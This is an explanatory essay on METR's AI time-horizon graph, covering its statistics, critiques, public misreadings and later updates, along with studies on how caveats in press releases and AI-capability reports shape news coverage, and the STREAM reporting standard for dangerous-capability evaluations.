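Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and, for illustration, β is 0.6. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, which divided by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below four hours, or about 48 minutes. At 98% success the odds are 49 to 1, and the same calculation puts the horizon 6.49 halvings below four hours.

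| Success rate required | Longest task, by human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes |
| 98% | under 3 minutes |

The fivefold drop between the first two rows is realistic. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The last row is much less trustworthy.

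### Why METR stops at 80%

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can't fit a model's results on easy tasks and hard tasks separately. As a result, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, explains in a January 2026 note for METR, improving only on the hardest tasks flattens a model's fitted curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it got no worse at any task.

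The problem grows as the required success rate rises. In the example, changing β from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the 80% horizon from 35 minutes to 61, and the 98% horizon from about one minute to about five.

Measuring high reliability directly would require a far bigger test. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed 99% of the time at any length, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

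Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found that METR's data also depart from the curve. They refitted the results of 26 models, letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. For some models with horizons in this range, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

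They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published points. The graph therefore seems to show accurately how models' ability on these software tasks has grown, but the labels in minutes and hours, which made it famous, are less well supported.

### Reading a four-hour horizon

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model can also run for a long time without doing a long task. METR would count solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split the work.

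It also doesn't mean that an employer can give the model every task shorter than four hours. The model in the example would fail 23% of one-hour tasks, and Kwa points out that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Trying again often won't help, because failures cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, and a user can't tell in advance which group a new task belongs to.

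The human times also describe people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. On some problems from METR's own code, its staff were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor four hours would take a staff member 13 to 48 minutes. This is one reason models could have a long time horizon even though experienced developers in METR's early-2025 trial were slower with AI on their own projects.

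The horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for science questions, contest maths and programming, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI made a similar point in *Where's my ten minute AGI*. People succeeded about 73% of the time on a set of simple computer chores that took them a median of about 112 seconds, while the best AI systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Yet AI could already find facts in a text that would take most people days to read. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

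Even for software, estimates of a single model's horizon are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to the graph in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, which is about two years of progress at the original paper's rate of one doubling every seven months. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

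A month later METR re-estimated it with more tasks and got 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The new estimate is consistent with the old one. But Kwa thinks that with intervals this wide, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, as companies competing for the top of the graph do.

### From a paper to a public symbol

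A later version of the March 2025 paper, titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), states the main qualifications in the caption of its first figure: the tasks are measured by how long they take human professionals, and the success rate is 50%. METR was less precise in its blog summary, where it proposed measuring AI "in terms of the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and mentioned software only in its predictions.

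People on social media soon broadened the claim. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that people were applying a result about software to tasks in general. They acknowledged that METR's researchers had made no such claim. None of the posts they saw mentioned that the trend might not hold for other kinds of thinking.

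Forecasters used the graph more carefully but relied on it heavily. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, argued that the pace at the time suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a skilled person can. The author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

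Such forecasts depend on assumptions that can't be drawn from the graph. Kwa notes that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how fast the growth itself accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate it.

In *The most important graph in AI*, Benjamin Todd accepts that most valuable work isn't made up of well-defined, hour-long tasks, and that this explains why AI hasn't automated more of it. But he argues that the graph suggests this is about to change, as models become able to complete projects lasting weeks. METR's tasks give only limited support for that conclusion, because they are all self-contained, while most projects that last months require people to work together. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job without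 a manager, since none of METR's tasks includes a conversation with a person.

Nguyen and Fithian write that the graph also helped start the campaign to slow down AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They mention comparisons of the graph with Moore's law, about the number of components on a microchip, and with the Keeling Curve of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Unlike those physical quantities, which people can measure directly, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks.

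In early 2026 an article by Grace Huckins in MIT Technology Review called METR's graph "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told Huckins that people were reading too much into it in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Von Arx's remark in his list of myths about the graph. Kwa told the magazine that the hype machine would strip out the caveats whatever METR did.

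Some caveats about the time horizon reach the public more often than others. The New York Times reporter, who spent an afternoon at METR's office, told readers that the tasks were limited to programming and AI research. But he described the horizon as the length of task that an AI agent could complete "reliably", and didn't mention the 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), both on METR's November 2026 update, make clear that the progress is on work whose results a computer can check, but neither explains that the horizon is for a 50% success rate.

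Writers may keep the limit to software because it makes a good story, in which AI codes brilliantly but lacks judgement, and drop "half the time" because it only weakens the main claim. Three articles are too few to establish a pattern, but dropping the 50% matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a reader who takes "reliably" to mean 98% of the time would overestimate the length of task the model can handle by a factor of about 90.

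### The Claude Mythos result

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had already acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the task suite was close to saturation. Many people on social media reacted with alarm. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Marcus describes as usually sober, worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph and that nobody could measure the limits of AI any more.

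In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at 50% success. At 80% or 95%, Mythos could still fall well short on the same tasks. He also objected to extending the curve indefinitely, pointing out that a baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't keep doubling until it leaves for college.

Marcus was right that the suite still contained tasks too hard for Mythos to do consistently. Wildeford's worry was also reasonable, since METR no longer trusted the top of its scale. The notice was a reason to be less certain of both high and low estimates of Mythos's ability.

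Marcus also predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, the test made from freelance projects. The best published score in mid-2026 fits his prediction, although it is for a different model. By November the best score was more than twice his upper figure of 20%. Marcus did not promise anything about the following year, but anyone who took his essay as reassurance about it would have been wrong within six months.

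*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, avoids both alarm and dismissal by counting completed tasks instead of taking the headline estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. It does so because the estimate's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least once and four reliably. These counts don't depend on a fitted curve, and they show both the model's progress and its inconsistency.

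All these reactions come from people who chose to write about the graph, and critics quote the most excitable posts. The reactions show that some readers made the mistakes METR had warned about, including readers with every opportunity to know better. They don't show how common those mistakes were, or what conclusions were drawn by the much larger number of people who saw the graph and wrote nothing. The graph's influence can't be isolated from other causes either, because someone alarmed by it in May 2026 had probably also used the models or read other news about them.

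### The case against the graph, and METR's answer

Nathan Witkin made the most thorough criticism of the measurement itself in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, an AI publication. Much of it concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. The original paper had about three successful attempts per task. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded slowness and that the people often lacked the right expertise, so the human times are too long. If he is right, the models' time horizons are too long as well.

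Witkin also found that about a third of the task families he could identify had public solutions, which models might have memorised. The tasks are also tidier than real work. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, no other people are involved, and the settings don't change by themselves. When METR's researchers scored the tasks for messiness, no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result, and concludes that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph.

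METR argues in its defence that the trend matters more than any single point. Kwa says the most important numbers in the paper were the doubling time of six to seven months and the resulting prediction of a horizon of one working month (167 hours) by 2030. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same.

Witkin replies that the errors may grow with the length of the task. A specialist might not be much faster than anyone else at looking up a fact, but could be far faster at a long debugging job.

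This objection is sound, but the effect is small over a wide enough range of task lengths. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks and four times too long for 16-hour tasks. Progress from one to the other would then be about eight doublings instead of ten, and a doubling time of seven months would become nearly nine. Growth would be noticeably slower but still very fast. Over a shorter range, the same kind of error has a larger effect. If the times are right at one hour and twice too long at 16 hours, four doublings become three. Kwa relays a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times.

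*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tested many of these concerns on METR's data. It included the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's own intervals leave out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much more sensitive, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts that people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so at least one of METR's choices makes models look worse, whereas most of Witkin's complaints imply that METR's choices make them look better. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time could change.

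*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also separates the level of the time horizons from their trend. It argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and METR's curve describes only a task of typical difficulty. Correcting this would shift forecasts by no more than about a year.

The choice of tasks and of starting date has a larger effect on the trend than the human times do.

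| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row are bound to be close, because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models. The differences in the rest of the table greatly affect forecasts. Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes is about five doublings short of a working month. Five doublings take 2.7 years at the rate since 2019, but 1.2 years at the fastest rate in the table. Two people looking at the same graph can therefore mean quite different rates by "the trend".

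Witkin's criticisms are good reasons to distrust claims like "this model can do five hours of work", but they don't justify his conclusion that the graph is meaningless. Slow contractors or hourly pay can't easily explain steady growth over several orders of magnitude, and METR found similar trends in other domains, though its data there were less robust.

### Where the graph stood in late 2026

METR stopped adding points to the old graph after Mythos. On 20 November 2026 it published a replacement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

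The increase from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to a 40-hour week is nearly three doublings. It came only 11 months after METR first measured Opus 4.5, and at the seven-month rate it would have taken about 20. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Still, the faster recent trend has been a much better guide to 2026 than the long-run trend that Kwa defended in January.

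Models did less well on the new open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use in their own work, and the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

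A day after the update, the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the graph with data on real work inside two AI companies. According to Faisal's summary, Naam estimated that the horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes, after an adjustment, for tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to AI, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's graph were 33 and 41 times longer.

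METR's own explanations give reason to expect a gap in that direction, because employees' tasks are messier and depend more on knowing the project. The exact ratios are less certain, because Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated their horizons from Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum. In the four-hour example, if 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall from 48 minutes to about 10 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would be zero, however good the model was.

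Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

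## Whether careful wording changes what readers take away

METR published long explanations of what its graph doesn't show, and many readers missed them. Kwa said the hype machine would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. Researchers have tested similar predictions at length in health news, where journalists write many of their stories from press releases that universities or journals issue about new papers.

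### From press release to news story

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice than the paper's, a stronger causal claim than the paper drew from a correlation, and a conclusion about people that the paper didn't draw from its work on animals or cells. For example, if a paper reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer, a release stating that wine causes cancer counted as exaggerated.

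| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did | News stories that exaggerated, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The odds of exaggeration in the news were 6.5, 20 and 56 times higher, respectively, when the release exaggerated. These ratios look larger than the difference in percentages because odds grow faster than percentages (81% is about four and a half times 18%). Most of the hype was already in the releases, which scientists normally approve, though journalists usually get the blame.

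The study was observational, so these figures can't prove that exaggeration in press releases caused exaggeration in the news. Journalists and press officers may exaggerate some findings independently. A journalist who never opened the release could read that stressed people drink more wine and infer cause and effect, just as the press officer did. Sumner and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because quotes and facts in the stories suggest that press releases were the main source. They also judged accuracy against each paper, so they counted a release as accurate if it repeated the paper's own exaggeration.

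*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) replicated most of the pattern with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. When a release overstated cause, 82% of news stories did too, compared with 16% when it didn't. For animal research, the figures were 72% and 9%. For advice, the link disappeared (49% and 60%). Bratton and colleagues suspect this was because of how they defined exaggerated advice. Under their definition, a journalist who added a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate would have counted as exaggerating.

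Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. In 2011, 57% of the releases that overstated cause got into the news, compared with 50% of those that didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in both university samples, exaggerated releases did slightly better in all three categories, and the confidence intervals don't rule out a real advantage. A Dutch study of 129 releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe, found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Press officers who think bolder claims get more attention may therefore be right, though the benefit is probably modest.

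### A trial that changed the releases

Testing whether wording itself makes a difference requires changing it at random. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) did this in *Claims of causality in health news*, using 312 health-related press releases that nine British press offices sent them before issuing. For some releases, the researchers suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" or "is linked to" instead of "increases" for a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only a trivial one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could refuse any suggestion. Researchers who didn't know which release had received which suggestion then examined 2,257 news stories.

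The first two columns of figures in the table compare the releases by randomly assigned group, whether or not the press offices followed the suggestions. The last two compare them by what the published release contained, regardless of group.

| Share of news stories | Suggestion made | No suggestion | Release had the careful wording | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
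| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| States whether the study can show cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

In the randomized comparison, only the four-point difference in headlines was statistically significant. The gaps on the right are much larger, but they are correlations, with the same weakness as those in the earlier studies.

The random comparison was weak because the press offices had already become more careful. The main claim matched the evidence in 82% of final releases without a suggestion and 91% of those with one, so the two groups of journalists read nearly the same kind of release. The groups differed more on the added sentence, which appeared in 40% of releases with the suggestion and 17% of those without it, a difference of 23 percentage points. The share of news stories with such a statement differed by five points. Dividing five by 23 implies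 that including the sentence in a release raised that share by about 22 points, close to the 20 points in the last row of the table. This estimate is rough, and the five-point difference could be chance, but the random result is at least consistent with the correlation.

The trial's findings on coverage are more reassuring for cautious writers. With or without the suggestions about headlines and claims, 55% of releases made the news. When a sentence on cause was suggested, 53% did, compared with 56% when it wasn't, and the confidence interval includes a fall in the odds of coverage of at most about a fifth. Releases that actually contained such a sentence got more coverage than those that didn't (66% against 52%), perhaps because press officers add caveats when they already expect interest.

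### How many caveats survive

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 releases from leading journals to the earlier university sample and found that only 14% of the releases about correlations warned readers against inferring cause. When the release had a warning, 46% of the news stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't.

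In the trial, a smaller share of caveats, 20%, made it from the press release into the story, probably in part because Adams and colleagues counted only explicit statements about cause and effect. Sumner and colleagues had also warned that if caveats became common, journalists might ignore them more often. Both figures mean that most stories dropped the caveat, which gives Kwa's pessimism some support. But the case for leaving caveats out assumes that they make no difference, and stories almost never included this kind of caveat unless the release did.

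A caveat that survives does affect how confident readers think the researchers are. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave people short science stories with and without caveats and asked them to rate how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100. A general call for more research lowered the rating by about 14 points (0.90 standard deviations), and a caveat that also gave a specific reason lowered it by 19 (1.18 standard deviations), both large effects. Readers' interest in the stories changed by less than half a point, and the data were over eight times more likely if caveats had no effect on interest than if they had one. In another version of the experiment, the stories were also just as easy to understand with the caveat as without.

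Bott and colleagues then tried caveats that made no sense. One story reported that testosterone made people worse at reading emotions, and its "caveat" was that testosterone also increased activity in part of the brain. Readers still rated the researchers about six points less confident. They were reacting partly to the word "caveat" itself, so a reader can become more cautious without knowing what to be cautious about. The experiments measured how confident readers thought the researchers were, not what readers themselves believed.

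Editors may matter more than readers, since they decide what to print. Bott and colleagues had journalism students choose press releases for a mock newsroom, and neither caveats nor softer headlines affected their choices. The students rarely mentioned the caveat when they rejected a release. Real editors, however, have more competing stories and less time. The Dutch researchers found a small negative link between caveats and coverage.

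Combining the survival rates with the effect on readers gives a rough estimate of what a caveat achieves. If including one in the release raises the share of stories that carry it by 20 to 36 percentage points, and each reader who sees it rates the researchers 19 points less confident, the average rating across all readers falls by about four to seven points. Even this estimate is probably too high, because Bott's participants had to click through the whole story, while journalists quoted in *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* doubt that many people finish one. The press officers interviewed for that study cared that a caveat was included, but did not necessarily mind where it appeared.

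News stories reproduce the strength of a press release's main claim much more reliably than they reproduce its caveats. When the release's wording matched the evidence, the headlines of 60% of news stories did too, and some people read only the headline. A limit that is part of the claim, as in "answers 87% of multiple-choice questions about wiring", is also harder to cut than a warning in the last paragraph.

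Some evidence indicates that journalists are more careful than their reputation suggests. David Jurgens and a colleague at the University of Michigan used a computer model to compare hundreds of thousands of papers and news articles. According to Poynter, they found that journalists may understate scientific findings, for example by replacing an exact number with "roughly". They consider journalists fairly careful, ZME Science (2022) reports. This is compatible with the health studies, because a reporter can sound less certain about a result without limiting what it applies to. For example, a reporter can write that an AI model beats "roughly" 94% of virologists and still leave out that the comparison was on a written test.

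### Experiments with descriptions of AI

Critics of AI coverage often object to words that make software sound human, such as "thinks" or "decides". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such words change opinions. The analysis covered 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. One version of the language-model text said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing is effective and whether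 AI is good for society.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with an effect and with no effect, and so can provide evidence that a treatment did nothing. With both technologies combined, the data supported no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on one. For recommendation systems alone, they supported no effect on ten and were inconclusive on three. For language models alone, they supported no effect on seven, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence of an effect on one, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. One weak result among so many comparisons could easily be chance.

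Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change) and had less faith in safety testing (about 37). So opinions can change in a single sitting. The second change is less certain, because the questions about testing differed before and after reading and this part of the experiment had no comparison group. The evidence favored no change in people's overall view of whether AI will replace human workers.

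The null result is good evidence that a few pages of human-sounding vocabulary have little immediate effect on these opinions. Hou and colleagues point out that an effect could still build up over years of exposure. The result also doesn't show that wording in general is harmless, because both versions of the text contained the same facts. A journalist who writes that an agent completes tasks "reliably" when it fails half of them has changed a fact, and the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't ask what people thought AI could currently do on any particular task.

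Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, varied the content of the warnings people read. All 500 participants saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot, on topics from diabetes to loneliness. The baseline group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and showing an example of a bad answer. Each group's cards presented the risks either in general terms or specifically for health, and either with or without an explanation of how chatbots produce such errors.

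| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Disclaimer only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use one | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards clearly lowered trust (by 0.45 standard deviations), and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. The explanations of how errors arise had no significant effect on trust. People who saw the cards were slightly, but not significantly, less confident about when to rely on a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to increase this confidence. Neither the health-specific versions nor the explanations increased it.

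Participants' written comments suggest why. Many concluded that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One wrote that some of the bad answers had seemed fine until the cards pointed out the problem. Another misread a privacy example as showing that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records, so a warning can itself lead readers to infer too much.

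Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about AI trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards narrowed the gaps in both trust and confidence. This finding is tentative because Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with two questions, and the analysis was one of several exploratory ones. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and managing a condition, but had no clear effect on that preference for emotional companionship or advice on healthy living.

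The experiment can't show whether the people who saw the cards would make better decisions. A trust score of 3.13 may be right for some tasks and a score of 2 for others, and lowering trust across the board could lead people to ignore good advice as well as bad. Because every group saw at least the short disclaimer, the experiment also can't show whether that disclaimer has any effect.

### What a benchmark's name adds

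Most people who hear about a benchmark learn only its name and a score, so their understanding of the score may depend largely on the name. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has one of the most dramatic names. It could suggest that humanity has only one test left to set, and that an AI that passes it will have overtaken us.

The test is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions with short or multiple-choice answers. One asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird, and another for a translation of an ancient script on a Roman tombstone. About 41% are mathematics. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say they intended it to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", so "last" refers to a type of test. They write that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended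 academic questions. Although the contact address on their paper begins with "agibenchmark", they add, in a passage quoted in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, that a high score alone would not suggest artificial general intelligence or the ability to do research independently.

The name can also make low scores misleading. Phan and colleagues tested every question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%, largely because of how the questions were chosen. A reader who saw that AI was failing humanity's last exam could reasonably have thought it knew very little. By the time Nature published the study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%.

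None of the experiments above tested a benchmark's name, so any harm from the name "Humanity's Last Exam" is a guess. Hou and colleagues' null result is a reason not to assume a large effect, but their participants read several pages of text, whereas someone reading a headline may see only the name. An inexpensive direct test would show people the same score and sample questions under either "Humanity's Last Exam" or "2,500 Hard Academic Questions", then ask what else they think the model can do. A third group, shown only the original name and the score, would help show whether the sample questions cancel the name's effect.

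### From universities to AI companies

The health studies probably apply best to organisations like METR, which publish research and depend on journalists to spread it. AI news also seems to follow the source's wording at least sometimes. The legal press repeated OpenAI's percentile for GPT-4 on the bar exam, and The Decoder's headline about rejected code was close to METR's own summary. Adams and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other kinds of caveat, because journalists seemed to respond to how cautious a claim sounded, not to the type of study behind it. They say this still needs confirming.

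Unlike a university, a company announcing its own model can reach millions of people directly through its website and social media, where journalists can neither drop its caveats nor add their own. A leading AI company also gets news coverage more easily than a university department, so it has less reason to fear that a caveat will lose it a story. But it may fear that caveats will drive away customers or investors, an effect none of these studies measured. Reporters can often try the product and call its critics, so they may depend less on the announcement than health reporters do on a press release.

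The usual way of measuring exaggeration can also fail for AI announcements. Sumner and colleagues compared each press release with a peer-reviewed paper. An AI company often writes both the technical report and the announcement, and if both overstate the result, comparing them will not reveal the exaggeration.

Admitting limitations may even make a company more credible. SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes an experiment in which readers found news significantly more credible when the scientists who ran a study disclosed its limits, but not when outside scientists did. The experiment was about scientists, so it doesn't show whether readers would respond to a company the same way or discount all its publications as advertising.

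The press offices in Adams and colleagues' trial volunteered, and many were already using cautious language, perhaps encouraged by outside pressure. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases overstating causation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their first study. The confidence intervals overlap, and the fall may have had other causes. Universities also lose very little by toning down a press release, whereas an AI company may lose its main selling point.

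## How to write up a proxy result

An AI company deciding what to report about a dangerous-capability test can use *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), which lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. The team started from common gaps in published model reports and revised the list on the advice of 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

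### The STREAM standard

STREAM's criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the evaluators built and marked it, elicitation, the results, the baseline and the conclusions. On each criterion, a report earns half a point for giving the minimum information and a full point for also giving all or most of the rest. For one baseline criterion, the minimum is how long people had and what resources they could use. A full point also requires how the evaluators motivated them and how long a typical question took. A company will find it harder to call its model an expert if it has to report, beside its electricians' average score, that they had no meter and only ninety seconds per question.

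The criteria on conclusions require more than most companies provide. A report should state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the company chose those scores before it ran the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer registers in advance that a score under 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory troubleshooting. The developer reasons that multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only slight evidence for the ability and would lead to further tests. Without a threshold set in advance, the developer could see a score of 65% and then decide that only 70% would have been worrying.

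A report should also state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. In another invented example, the developer would have raised the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions had held. Two of them were that the model beat the average expert on two or more benchmarks and that it raised novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A company can earn every point with a bad test if it tells readers enough to see that the test is bad, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also counts only what appears in the model report, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up in the benchmark's original paper.

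*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published before it existed. Several of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as one set for human markers and another for automatic ones, so the paper counted 23. Eight of these were fully met by at least one company, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No company printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation or stated what would have falsified its conclusions. On any single test, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met no more than five of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 no more than 11 of 23.

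The three companies were among the most open in early 2025, so these results probably make the industry look more open than it was. They also show that much of the improvement would be easy, since each company left out details that another had included.

Missing details can make a result look more reassuring than it is. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress in troubleshooting. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, but when SecureBio required the models to find every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation about format only later. However, OpenAI did not warn readers that both models might have reached the ceiling of the easier version.

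Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the company's chart, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, the new chart gives a very different impression of the model.

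### Information that stays with the score

Many people see a score on a leaderboard or in an advertisement and never open the model report. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) doubt that evaluators will fill in long forms, because earlier schemes that relied on this were not widely adopted. Their system instead collects existing records automatically. For each result, it shows whether others could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether it can be compared with other reports.

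The researchers interviewed 12 people who build, use or make policy about AI evaluations (the abstract says ten). Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could reproduce a result. The policy specialists had little time to piece together technical details and wanted clear takeaways. The system therefore opens in a plain-language view, with notes such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark has a short summary of what it measures, its main caveat and who it is for. Specialists can switch to a view that lists the missing settings.

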